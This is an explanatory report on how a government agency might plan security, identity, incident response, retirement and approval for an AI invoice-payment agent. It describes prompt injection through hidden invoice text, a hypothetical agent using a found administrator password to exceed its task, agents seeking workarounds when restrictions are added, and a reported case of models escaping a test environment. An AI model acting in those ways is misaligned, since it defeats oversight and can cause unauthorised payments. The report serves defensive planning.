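The plan would therefore benefit from some protections that work even if the agent treats a false invoice as genuine. In this design, the agent chooses a supplier number and the database fills in the bank account from the supplier's record. An invoice with new bank details can't redirect the payment, because the agent can't change the account. The agent could still pick the wrong supplier or amount, so the supervisor still needs to check both.

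**Human approval.** A plan can easily overstate how much protection human approval provides. At the limit of 200 drafts a day, a supervisor with two hours for approvals would have 36 seconds for each draft. The entry should give the expected workload as well as the approver's job title, so the authorising official can see whether the review is realistic. If it isn't, the agency can lower the limit or assign more supervisors.

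### Incidents and shutdown

An ordinary incident plan covers attacks and leaks but may not cover an agent that exceeds its task without being attacked. NIST, NSA and CISA call this an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". They define it as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. If an attacker gives the instruction, for example through prompt injection, the agencies count the action as instructed and don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

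Applied to the invoice agent, the definitions would probably work like this:

- Hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to prepare an inflated payment. This is a cybersecurity incident, because an attacker gave the instruction.
- The agent can't match an invoice, finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to raise the amount on the purchase order. This is a control incident, and probably a cybersecurity incident as well.
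- The agent tries the password, but it no longer works. This is a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.
- The agent reads $1,000 as $10,000. This is an ordinary mistake.

All of these except the near-miss would look the same to the supervisor, who would see a draft for too much money. Finding the cause could take days. The plan should therefore base the first response on what staff can see, and leave the classification until after the investigation.

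The three agencies recommend severity scores but leave developing a common scale to future work, so for now an agency needs its own scale. A bad draft that the supervisor rejects might be level 1, a bad payment in the nightly file level 2, and any use of a system outside the plan level 3.

Not all ten practices in their guide suit an agency that rents a model. Such an agency can do little about copies of the model's weights, for instance, because the provider holds them. But it can run drills, check that its monitoring works and prepare a quick way to stop the agent. The three agencies say in the guide that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents, but in its press release the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt them.

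The agencies also want developers to have policies on when to take a model or test offline, and want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause and restart, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. For an invoice agent, it makes sense to let any supervisor stop the agent but have a senior official decide whether to restart it. If the agent prepares 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, two hours spent looking for an executive could mean 50 more bad drafts. The guide's recovery practice calls for verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

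Stopping the agent doesn't stop the payments it has already prepared. If a supervisor has approved some of them, they will go to the treasury that night unless somebody removes them from the file. The shutdown entry should therefore include these steps:

1. Disable the agent's account in the payments database.
2. Hold its drafts, and any approved payments that haven't gone to the treasury.
3. Cancel its access to the mailbox, the purchase orders and the model.
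4. Preserve the logs and the agent's memory as evidence.
5. Return new invoices to the clerks.

The last step works only if clerks still know how to enter invoices, so the agency should check this in a drill before the agent goes live.

A separate account for the agent helps an organisation limit what it suspends during an incident. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that ordinary incident procedures can leave an organisation unable to tell how far an AI incident extends, and that it may then suspend far more than it needs to. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, the agency would have to lock out the clerk too, and might shut down the whole database while it worked out who had done what.

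Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems for monitoring. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI monitoring in their test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The volume is less of a problem for one invoice agent, since a person could read the full record of ten drafts each day.

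The plan also needs contacts for people outside the agency. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticised NIST's guidance for leaving victims exposed. The criticism seems partly fair. The three agencies' ten practices include coordination with affected parties, and the agencies recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But both are voluntary for the organisation whose agent caused the harm, so a victim depends on its cooperation. The invoice agent's plan should name someone to warn suppliers, and give an address that staff monitor, to avoid a delay like the one Services Australia had in seeing OpenAI's warning.

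### Which plans have to change

The agent's full entry belongs in the security plan for the platform that runs it. That plan also needs an entry for the connection to the model provider, which is outside the agency's authorisation boundary.

The plan for each system that the agent uses needs a shorter entry that covers the six controls in GSA's table and describes the data that moves. The email system's entry would show that the agent can read one mailbox but can't send anything, while the purchase order system's entry would show read-only access. The treasury's plan doesn't need an entry, because the agent never connects to the treasury. But if the agreement for the nightly file describes the payments as prepared by clerks, the agency should correct the agreement.

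GSA's policy had a loophole that agencies shouldn't copy. It required details on particular controls only "when Bot-specific actions, attribution, or interaction can be ascertained". A system owner who knew nothing about a bot could read this as permission to omit the details. An agent's plan should list any missing details, and the system owner should refuse the agent an account until someone supplies them.

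This is a lot of work to do by hand. An agency with 30 agents, each using four systems, would have 120 of the shorter entries. With six controls in each entry, it would have 720 answers to keep current. Replacing one agent's model or owner could affect several plans.

### One register for many plans

A central register can reduce the copying. It holds one record for each agent, listing the agent's owner, versions, accounts, permissions, connections and current status. The team that runs the agent writes the record. The parts that concern a particular system then go into that system's plan, and the system owner confirms them before the agent gets access. If the team later wants the invoice agent to read a second mailbox, it changes the record, and the owner of the email system receives a request to approve the change.

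This division of work fits the GSA auditors' conclusions about who should keep plans current. It doesn't settle who pays to keep the register up to date, which may be the harder problem.

A register also creates a new weakness. If nobody registers an agent, it will be missing from every plan that depends on the register, but those plans will still look complete. The inaccurate lists at the SBA and HUD give little reason to trust voluntary reporting.

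The agency can look for gaps by comparing the register with the accounts that exist in each system:

| Registered? | Live account? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Normal, if the permissions match |
| No | Yes | An unregistered agent, or another program that needs an owner |
| Yes | No | An agent that hasn't started, has retired or is using a different account |

This comparison would miss an agent that works under an employee's login, because the account belongs to a person. It would also miss an agent that an employee runs on an outside service, copying data in and out by hand. The agency could look for these agents by checking its network records for traffic to model providers and its spending records for subscriptions, though neither check would find them all.

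Prevention is more reliable where the agency controls access. If the payments database issues keys only to agents with a registration number, a team that skips the register won't get a working agent. An attacker could use the register to find the agents with the most access, so it needs strong protection and should never hold the keys.

### Would a longer plan protect anything?

Adding a dozen entries to a security plan could just give an agency more paperwork to neglect. GSA had detailed instructions for its plans, but the instructions alone didn't get the plans updated.

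The objection is strong for entries that staff write once and nobody compares with the system. It is weaker for entries that software can check. Each night, a program could read the agent's settings and compare them with the plan:

| Setting | Plan | Live system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Approved version | Approved version | Match |
| Sub-agents | Off | Off | Match |
| Drafts per day | 200 | 2,000 | Mismatch |
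| Can change supplier records | No | Yes | Mismatch |

The two mismatches would go to the agent's owner and the database's security staff the next morning. Software can fully check five of the 12 items in the invoice agent's entry and partly check another five. For example, it can confirm that a supervisor approved every payment, but not that the supervisor read the invoice.

To make this possible, staff have to record settings as structured data. A program can compare an entry such as "Drafts per day: 200", but not a statement such as "the agent has appropriate limits". NIST already encourages machine-readable plans and intends to release the finished overlays in several data formats. Those formats would help software find controls missing from a plan, but an agency would still have to connect the plan to its live systems.

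Someone can remove a mismatch between the system and the plan by correcting the system or by editing the plan. GSA did something similar when it removed requirements that its bot programme wasn't meeting. The agent's owner therefore shouldn't be able to approve changes to the plan without someone else's agreement. If the agency needs 2,000 drafts a day, someone has to explain how supervisors will review ten times as many payments.

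The checking program can also fail unnoticed, as HUD's logging did. NIST, NSA and CISA include validating and securing monitors among their ten practices. A simple test is to change a harmless setting and see whether the alert arrives.

The evidence that machine checks would help is indirect. At GSA, a nightly comparison of plans and accounts could have exposed some of the bots missing from the plans years before the audit. It would not have caught attended bots, because they worked under employees' accounts.

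Even a perfect match shows only that the plan is accurate. An agent with permission to change bank details would pass every check if the plan listed that permission. People must still judge whether the agent should have that access and whether its supervisors have enough time to oversee it. The plan should keep the written explanations people need for those decisions, but the agency can cut entries that neither a person nor a program will use.

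## How should an AI agent be identified, given access and retired?

According to its security plan, the invoice agent logs in under its own identity, works only for accounts payable and can't approve payments. These entries are true only if the agency enforces them on every request the agent makes to another system. The agency also has to remove the agent's access when its work ends.

### One request, from instruction to draft payment

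Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $4,200 that matches a purchase order. The email starts the agent but gives it no authority, because the supplier has no say over the agency's payments. The authority comes from the head of accounts payable, who owns the agent and has given it a standing instruction to prepare a draft for every invoice that matches an order. In a well-designed system, the request would go through these steps:

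1. The platform that runs the agent starts a new copy of it, confirms that the copy is running the approved software, and issues it a certificate that lasts an hour. The certificate links the copy's name to a secret key.
2. The agent's model compares the invoice with the order and proposes a draft payment of $4,200. The model holds no credentials (passwords, keys or other proofs that would let it into the database). A separate program holds them and turns the proposal into a request.
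3. The program presents the certificate to the agency's token server and receives a token, which is a signed digital pass. The token names the agent and the head of accounts payable, allows the agent to create drafts in the payments database, and expires after five minutes.
4. The database checks the token's signature and expiry time. It then asks a central policy service whether the agent is still on the agency's register, still has permission to create drafts, and is still under its limit of 200 a day.
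5. The database creates the draft. It records the agent's name and copy, the head of accounts payable, the invoice, the token's number and the result of the check.

A supervisor then approves or rejects the draft as before. Each credential in these steps lasts at most an hour, whereas a thief who copied the sample plan's 30-day key could use it for up to a month.

### Three ways to give an agent access

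The quickest arrangement is to let the agent use the head's account. NIST's article *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) reports that giving agents personal and work credentials "has quickly become a common pattern", though it gives no figures. If the head can both create and approve payments, the agent can do both too, regardless of its plan. The log will record everything the agent does as the head's actions. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, neither the head nor the agency will be able to prove whether the head or the agent made it.

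An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's local account causes the same problem, even if nobody gave it a password. NIST expects people to keep running agents this way because it is convenient, and suggests confining the agents to a sandbox.

A shared service account at least shows that a program acted. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent launched to a tight deadline. To keep things simple, the team reuses a service account with broad procurement permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Nobody has been named as the agent's sponsor, the person answerable for it.

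The story is invented, so it can't show how often this happens, but the shortcut at the start is ordinary. The payments agency could easily make the same mistake by giving the new agent the old invoice bot's account. If a reporting program also uses that account, the log won't show which of them created a draft, and blocking the account to stop the agent will also stop the reports.

Service accounts often use keys that last for months or years. Such a key doesn't prove who is using it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

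The five-step arrangement gives the agent its own identity and short-lived permission from a named person. It takes the most work to set up, especially with old systems. If the payments database accepts only a username and password, the agency could put a gateway in front of it that checks tokens and holds the password without revealing it to the agent. The database's log would then show only the gateway, so investigators would need the gateway's log as well.

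| | The head's account | Shared service account | Own identity, short-lived permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | The head acted | One of several programs acted | The agent acted on the head's authority |
| What the agent can do | Anything the head can, including approving payments | Anything that any program on the account needs | Look up suppliers and create drafts |
| How long a stolen credential works | Until someone changes the password | Often months or years | Five minutes for a token, up to an hour for the certificate's key |
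| Who is affected by a block | The head | Every program on the account | Only the agent |
| Work to set up | Almost none | Little | Most |

The extra work is worth it for an agent that prepares payments. An agency that can't manage it yet would do better to give the agent a service account that nothing else uses, with narrow permissions, than to use either of the shared arrangements.

### Checking every request

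The May 2026 guidance from the six cyber security agencies recommends most of the features in the five steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving each agent a unique cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. An organisation should keep a trusted register of agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. It should replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. A central service should check identity and permission at each request, and the agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action.

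The guidance offers no test results for these measures, but arithmetic supports at least the last two. At its limit of 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, the invoice agent creates 25 an hour. Suppose the agency withdraws the agent's permission but the database checks only the token. At that rate, the agent could create up to 25 more drafts before a one-hour token expires, or about two before a five-minute token does. If the database also checks each request with the policy service, it will refuse the next one.

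*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also recommends short-lived identities, but with a check at each critical operation. Limiting checks to critical operations could matter for an agent that makes thousands of harmless lookups a minute. The invoice agent might make five requests for each draft, or 1,000 a day, which is few enough for software to check them all.

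A drawback of central checks is that when the policy service breaks down, every agent that depends on it has to stop or work unchecked. The agency should decide in advance which of these will happen, because staff facing a backlog of invoices will be tempted to let the requests through. For payments, the database should reject the agents' requests, and clerks should take over the work.

### What OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE do

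*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists several existing standards that NIST is considering for agents. Three of them cover most of the invoice agent's request.

OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving software limited access to a service without handing over a password. The "Auth" stands for authorization, in the sense of permission to use a service rather than an official's acceptance of risk. The token in step 3 would be an OAuth token. Many agents already depend on the standard because the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, uses it.

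Anyone who obtains an ordinary OAuth token can use it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a stolen token less useful by requiring the holder to prove that it also has a matching secret key. Ordinary tokens also tend to describe permissions broadly, so that "create drafts", for example, covers both a $4,200 draft and a $42,000 one.

OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and adds a token that identifies the person who has logged in. The agency could use it to confirm that the standing instruction came from the head of accounts payable, but not that the head would agree with a particular draft three months later.

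SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives identities to running programs. Its companion software, SPIRE, can check a program before issuing its identity, as the platform does in step 1. That identity shows which software is calling the database. But the identity remains valid if a malicious email misleads the agent, because the software hasn't changed. The check also covers only what runs on the agency's platform, so the agency has to trust the model provider to run the model version it promised.

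The agency also needs policy software, such as the service in step 4, to determine whether the agent has reached its daily limit, because none of the three does this. Booth and colleagues suggest Next Generation Access Control, a standard that can change permissions in response to events.

The question of what an agent's name should refer to is also unsettled. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent*, Flanagan (2026) reports on a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains OAuth. Participants discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. People working on OAuth have not always distinguished the two. If the agency runs eight copies of the invoice agent under one name and one of them misbehaves, staff may have to stop all eight.

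Flanagan also warns that identifying agents could expose the people behind them if different services can connect the activities of one person's agents. A service can often confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. If the invoice agent had to fetch documents from a supplier's website, the supplier would need proof that the agency sent it, but not the name of the head of accounts payable, which the agency could keep in its own log.

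### When one agent passes work to another

Delegation is easiest to control when the agent can do only what both it and the person it works for may do:

usable permissions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions

The head is allowed to approve payments but the agent is not, so approval is outside the overlap of their permissions. The same rule would fix the calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, because an employee who is allowed to see three calendars would get answers from only those three.

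Access is harder to manage when the chain of delegation is longer. Suppose the agency decides to allow sub-agents after all, and the invoice agent passes a Polish invoice to a translation agent. If it also passes on its own token, the translation agent can create draft payments, and the log will attribute them to the invoice agent. If the agency instead gives the translation agent permanent access to the mailbox, the agent will keep that access after it finishes the translation.

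It would be better to issue a new token for the translation agent. The token would list the whole chain, from the head to the invoice agent to the translation agent, and allow the translation agent to read one invoice for two minutes. Each link would get no more permission or time than the one before it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly call for expiry times and a recorded chain of grants when agents delegate.

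The standards for this are unfinished. NIST's August article mentions Transaction Tokens, a developing specification that would carry information about permission along a chain of people and agents and help to narrow that permission at each step. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper that the OpenID Foundation published in October 2025, has separate use cases for repeated delegation between agents, agents that serve several users, and permission that has to last while an agent works unattended.

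Delegation is harder still between organisations, because the translation company's systems would have to recognise the agency's tokens. Even within the US government, agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to August remarks by Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). His office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

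### A permitted action for the wrong purpose

Suppose the supplier's invoice contains hidden text stating that the agreed price has risen to $42,000, and the agent uses that figure. The agent's identity is genuine, its token is valid, it is allowed to create drafts and it has made only 60 today. Every check succeeds, so the database creates a draft for ten times the right amount.

Identity controls can establish that the agent may create drafts, but not that a particular draft is correct. This is their main limit. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. They don't answer either question.

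A statement of intent from the agent would help little here, because the agent does "intend" to pay the new price. More detailed permissions could help more. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a token specify, for example, one draft of up to $4,200 for one supplier. But the agency has to decide where that limit comes from. If the agent supplies it, the agent will ask for $42,000. The database will refuse the inflated draft if a separate program takes the limit from the purchase order, which the agent can't edit.

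Even this wouldn't catch an invoice for goods that never arrived. The database would also need to check a delivery record, an ordinary accounting control that has little to do with the agent's identity.

NIST warns that people who get too many requests to approve new permissions start to click "allow" without thinking, and compares this with attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. An agent's requests for help can also become a way to ask users for their passwords. As one alternative to approving each permission separately, NIST mentions a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. A supervisor already reviews each of the invoice agent's drafts, and adding approvals for every token would probably make that review worse.

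### How far NIST's project has got

NIST has not issued a standard or a finished guide on agent identity. The concept paper came out as a draft on 5 February 2026, with comments due by 2 April. It proposes that the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example security systems, use commercial products to test existing standards on agents and publish a practical guide.

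The first project would cover only agents used inside an organisation that can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, like the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. This is a reasonable place to start, but website owners would have to wait for later work on outside agents.

The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and replaced the fixed comment period with rolling feedback. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". Ten months after the concept paper, the NCCoE has yet to publish a draft project description.

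One commenter, the digital identity company SpruceID, asked NIST to compare OAuth with digital credentials that contain an agent's permissions. SpruceID has a commercial interest in such credentials, but a fair comparison of the two approaches' security, cost and ability to scale would help agencies choose between them.

The August article draws on the public comments and NIST's other discussions with people in the field. It mostly describes bad habits that organisations should avoid. On 27 October, Booth and three colleagues published the promised second article, on the principles of good design. Both are blog articles, so neither imposes requirements on agencies.

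The most complete part of NIST's work in this area is its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which aren't specific to agents. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) says the guidelines give agencies and cloud providers recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The agency with the payments database could use them now, and the August article says that the technology for short-lived, narrow credentials already exists. The agency has less guidance for long chains of delegation.

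### Retiring an agent

GSA set up its bot programme without considering how to retire a bot, and people kept access for months after bots were retired. An agency can avoid this by writing the retirement procedure before the agent goes live, while the people who gave it access still remember what they gave.

The procedure needs triggers that don't depend on someone remembering the agent. For the invoice agent, any of these could start it:

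- The agency replaces the agent or no longer needs its work.
- The authorising official withdraws approval.
- The owner leaves and nobody takes over within five working days.
- The agent's account reaches its 90-day expiry date without a renewal.
- The model provider withdraws the approved version, and the agency decides not to adopt another.

The head of accounts payable, as the agent's owner, is responsible for completing its retirement. The register should also name a deputy, in case the agent is being retired because its owner has left. The owner sets a retirement date, stops new invoices from reaching the agent and gives unfinished ones to the clerks. Supervisors decide what to do with the drafts still waiting.

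The platform manager then stops every running copy and disables the agent's identity before anyone closes its individual accounts. An agent that loses one permission mid-task might look for another way to finish it, as some of Anthropic's agents did when they met restrictions.

The table gives suggested deadlines, counted from the retirement date. Each deadline is for removing the access, not for requesting its removal. Specifying this avoids the dispute GSA had with its auditors over what "14 days" meant.

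| What to remove or update | Who does it | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity and its ability to get tokens | Platform manager | 1 hour | The token server refuses a test request |
| Its accounts and permissions in the payments database, mailbox and purchase order system | Each system's owner | 1 working day | A dated list from each system showing no live access |
| Its keys for the model and tools | Platform manager | 1 working day | Each service rejects the old key |
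| Access that the owner, supervisors and developers had only because of the agent | Each system's owner | 1 working day | A list of names with the time of each removal |
| The register and the security plans | The agent's owner and each system's owner | 14 days | Entries marked "retired", with the date |
| The agent's memory and the provider's copies of its data | Platform manager | 30 days | A deletion record and the provider's written confirmation |

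Some people will need to keep part of their access for other work, such as a supervisor who still has to approve payments that clerks prepare. The list should give the reason for each exception, so that nobody later mistakes it for an oversight. The agency should also keep the agent's logs and any parts of the agent's memory that an investigation or the law requires.

The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) can automate some of the removal. This standard lets a central system create, update and remove accounts in other systems, and Booth and colleagues list it as a possible way to revoke agents' identities. Staff have to remove accounts by hand in systems that don't support it. Tokens may also keep working after an account is removed, until they expire. This is a minor problem with five-minute tokens, but a serious one with a forgotten key that lasts a year. If a developer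 copied such a key, closing the developer's account won't disable it, so the agency has to cancel the key itself.

After someone removes an agent's access, a different person should try the old credentials and confirm that each system refuses them. A removal request doesn't prove that anyone removed the access, and neither does an automatic message that the request succeeded. The tester should also check the log for the reason for each refusal, because a login can also fail when the system is offline.

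The tester should repeat the test 30 days later, and whenever staff restore one of the systems from a backup, because an old copy of the payments database could bring the agent's account back. The agency should never give the agent's name to a new agent, or a future investigator could confuse the two in the logs.

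## When should an agent be approved, and what should require a new approval?

The invoice agent now has a security plan, an identity and a retirement procedure, but nobody has decided that it may run. An agency can make that decision in four main ways, and can combine them:

| Regime | The decision | Who makes it | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval before use | The agent may run with all its planned functions | Authorising official | Security plan, assessment report, plan of action | The agent changes while the package waits, or the official approves good paperwork |
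| Cover under an existing approval | The agent adds little risk to a system that already has approval | Often the system owner or the platform's security staff | The existing approval and a short package on the agent | Nobody with authority considers what the agent does |
| Staged approval | The agent may do this much now, and more after certain results | Authorising official | Results from the previous stage | Good results at one stage say little about the next |
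| Continuous authorisation | Approval stays in force while monitoring shows acceptable risk | Authorising official | A first approval, then monitoring data | The monitoring stops or measures the wrong things |

### Full approval, or cover under an existing one

Full approval gives the official the most control, because the agent can't process a live invoice until the official is satisfied. But agents change quickly and reviews can be slow. According to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook*, a guide by federal staff and technology company employees, agencies often freeze a system's updates during the review to keep the documents accurate, unless a critical security flaw appears. The system may be out of date by the time the official signs. If the invoice agent's review took nine months, the model provider might no longer offer the version that the assessor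 tested.

The official may also have little time to check the system beyond its documents. In *Outpaced*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Carroll writes that one military official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. A complete package in a familiar format then substitutes for evidence that the system is secure. Some teams look for an official who asks for less, a practice called "authorizing official shopping".

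Covering an agent under an existing approval is much faster. GSA used a version of this for bots, whose packages became part of the authorisation for the platform that ran them. Reusing earlier work is sound because, according to Carroll, an application designed for an approved military platform can inherit more than 80% of its required controls. The invoice agent might inherit encryption, log storage and the locks on the data centre.

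However, inheriting 80% of the controls does not mean that 80% of the risk is covered. None of the inherited controls would determine whether the agent should be able to create payments. GSA's arrangement also left a gap, because the platform's approval did not cover the systems that the bots logged in to.

An agency can reuse evidence from earlier security plans and still make a separate approval decision for each project. *AI in Action*, an undated account by the health insurance agency CMS, describes a team that needed approval for an urgent project. An adviser, Gus Borjas, searched about 250 security plans for descriptions of the same components and helped the team reuse them. The project got its own approval in one month instead of more than three. The invoice agent's team could reuse the platform's entries in the same way, which would give the official more time to consider the payments.

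### Staged approval

Under staged approval, the official decides in advance how the agent's access will grow and what it has to achieve first. The stages for the invoice agent might be:

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepares drafts from old invoices in a test copy of the database | 300 drafts without an error, and no success for a set of planted attacks |
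| 2 | Creates 20 real drafts a day, while a clerk prepares the same payments separately | 300 drafts without an error |
| 3 | Creates up to 200 real drafts a day, with a supervisor reviewing each one | None; any further step needs a new approval |

By the approximation used earlier for clean tests, 300 drafts without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. At 20 drafts a day, stage 2 would take at least 15 working days. An upper limit of 0.1% would need 3,000 clean drafts, or 150 working days. The agency therefore has to choose between a long trial and more uncertainty. It should also decide beforehand what happens after a mistake. With one error, it would need roughly 475 drafts in total to support the same 1% limit.

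These figures apply only to ordinary mistakes. Invoices from honest suppliers are a poor test of whether the agent resists a dishonest supplier, and an attacker may wait until stage 3, when supervisors are busier. The first stage therefore includes planted attacks, and the agency should repeat them with new examples at each later stage.

An agent's results with one kind of access also don't carry over to another. Preparing 3,000 correct drafts is little evidence that an agent can safely change suppliers' bank details.

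The other danger is that the agent moves up a stage by default. When Will reported that a USDA security lead considered constant human review "untenable", the reason was a lack of staff, not good test results. An agency short of staff could drop the review in stage 3 without anyone deciding that the agent's test results justified it.

### Continuous authorisation

Continuous authorisation suits software that changes often. According to Carroll, the Air Force software unit Kessel Run set up an early version in 2018, in which approval covered the unit's process for building and testing updates instead of each update. Similarly, the payments agency could let revised instructions for the invoice agent go live without another signature if they passed the agreed tests.

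This doesn't help with the first approval, because ATARC makes an initial authorisation one of the entry conditions, along with monitoring of every control at a suitable frequency and rigour. If the agency meets these conditions, the approval doesn't need an end date, though the authorising official remains accountable for the risk.

An approval without an end date depends heavily on monitoring, and agencies have a poor record of doing it. Continuous monitoring became a formal federal requirement in 2014, but Carroll considers it still one of the least consistently performed parts of the process. GSA never built the monitoring it had promised for its bots, so an agency in its position that switched to continuous authorisation would in effect have given its bots permanent approval.

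Monitoring can also measure the wrong things. ATARC suggests raising an alert on a high-risk system if the agency takes more than 72 hours on average to detect an incident, or if more than 5% of users have elevated access. These measures are reasonable for a conventional system, but an invoice agent could regularly pay the wrong supplier without triggering either alert. Incidents that nobody detects aren't included in the average detection time. The agency would need measures of the agent's work, such as the share of drafts that supervisors reject and the share of planted errors that they catch.

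The approval should also depend on the monitoring continuing to work. For example, the database could refuse the agent's requests if the agency has received no logs for an hour. Otherwise, a failure like HUD's, where nobody noticed that the bot platform wasn't storing logs, would leave the approval in force without working monitoring.

For the invoice agent, a combination would probably work best. The official could give full approval to the three stages, reuse the platform's existing evidence, and move to continuous authorisation once the agent had spent some months in stage 3 and the agency had shown that its monitoring worked.

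### How long does approval take?

Nobody knows how long approvals usually take. ATARC's guide gives a range of 6 to 36 months and a cost that sometimes exceeds $1.5 million per system, but cites no source for either. The time range is best treated as an estimate by people who work on approvals, some of whom sell products meant to speed them up.

Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline data on the whole process or any stage of it and found none. The best substitute was a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approvals took up to 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to official portals. Twenty projects from one firm can't represent the whole government, and the maximum doesn't show how long approval typically takes. At CMS, the team with the urgent project expected to wait three to nine months.

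Estimates of how long approval takes differ partly because people measure from different points. Programme managers count from the award of the contract, while authorising officials count from when they receive a complete package. If a team spends ten months after the award preparing a package and the official spends two months reviewing it, the programme manager counts twelve months and the official counts two.

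An agency needs a baseline to tell whether a reform has made approvals faster. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 may help, because it sets timelines for military approvals and requires regular reports to Congress on decisions and denials. A civilian agency could start by recording when each agent's approval was requested, when the package was complete and when the decision was made.

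### The case for caution

In their May 2026 guidance, the six cyber security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to increase the agents' access and independence gradually. They recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role and when to roll it back. They also say that, until standards mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

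Their best reason is that tests of agents are still unreliable. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests only partly reproduce real conditions. But this is a stronger argument for starting small than for a long review. If the available tests can't show that an agent is safe, another six months of paperwork won't either, whereas a cap of 20 drafts a day limits the damage from any problem the tests missed.

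The agency can return the invoice agent to stage 2 in minutes, but it may never recover money already sent to a thief. An action that is hard to undo therefore needs more evidence beforehand than one a clerk can correct the next morning.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on 24 July, this time on its own. It recommended beginning with "clearly defined, lower-risk use cases" and increasing agents' autonomy only as confidence and safeguards improve. The advice is not binding. It calls for approval points for higher-risk activities but doesn't specify which official must approve each increase in autonomy or what test result would justify it, so an Australian agency would have to add both.

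The directorate was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The models reached the internet partly through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. The incident is a warning about stage 1 of a staged approval, because a test can affect real systems. Somebody therefore has to approve the test environment before the agent enters it.

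### The case against slow approval

The main argument for fast approval is that delay also harms people. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software was the reason "a bunch of civilians had died" while fixes for known problems waited for authorisation. This is one person's recollection, taken from a podcast, and Carroll gives no details of the incident. Carroll rightly concludes only that civilians "may have died" because of the delay.

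Suppose the payments agency finds that the invoice agent obeys instructions hidden as white text on a white background, and approval of a fix takes 30 working days. At 200 drafts a day, the agent would prepare 6,000 drafts before the agency could fix a flaw it already knew about.

If the agent's launch is delayed, by contrast, clerks continue to enter invoices as they always have. That costs money and the clerks make mistakes, but the agency knows roughly what those mistakes are. The argument about delayed fixes is therefore much stronger for changes to a running agent than for the first approval of a new one.

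Carroll also argues that many assessments are "compliance theater", completed checklists that miss the real risks. Assessment methods range from a phone call to an inspection of the equipment. Some assessors ask for documents about physical hardware even when the system runs in a cloud service. AI would make this worse because few people understand both the models and the approval process.

Some officials share the concern about checklists. In GovCIO Media's *Agencies Push to Rethink ATOs as Continuous Risk Management*, NIST's Victoria Yan Pillitteri says that organisations treating authorisation as a paperwork exercise are doing it wrong, because NIST expects them to adapt its controls to their own risks. Gary Buchanan, chief information officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asks whether anyone has ever seen a stack of papers secure something. Assessors can still use paperwork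 to work out where to look, though GSA's plans were too incomplete for that.

Carroll proposes requiring a short list of critical controls before approval, then replacing the rest of the checklist with continuous automated red teaming. AI agents would attack the system repeatedly and without warning throughout its life, and compliance staff would retrain to supervise those agents. For example, an automated attacker could send hundreds of false invoices a week to a test copy of the invoice agent and report any that got through. This would probably find hidden-text attacks much sooner than a yearly assessment would.

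The proposal would be less useful for problems that don't involve an attack, such as a supervisor who has stopped reading the drafts. It is also untested. Carroll illustrates it with an imaginary drone project, and acknowledges that the attacking agents may be inaccurate and staff may trust them too much. The brief deals with military software in general rather than with approvals for AI agents.

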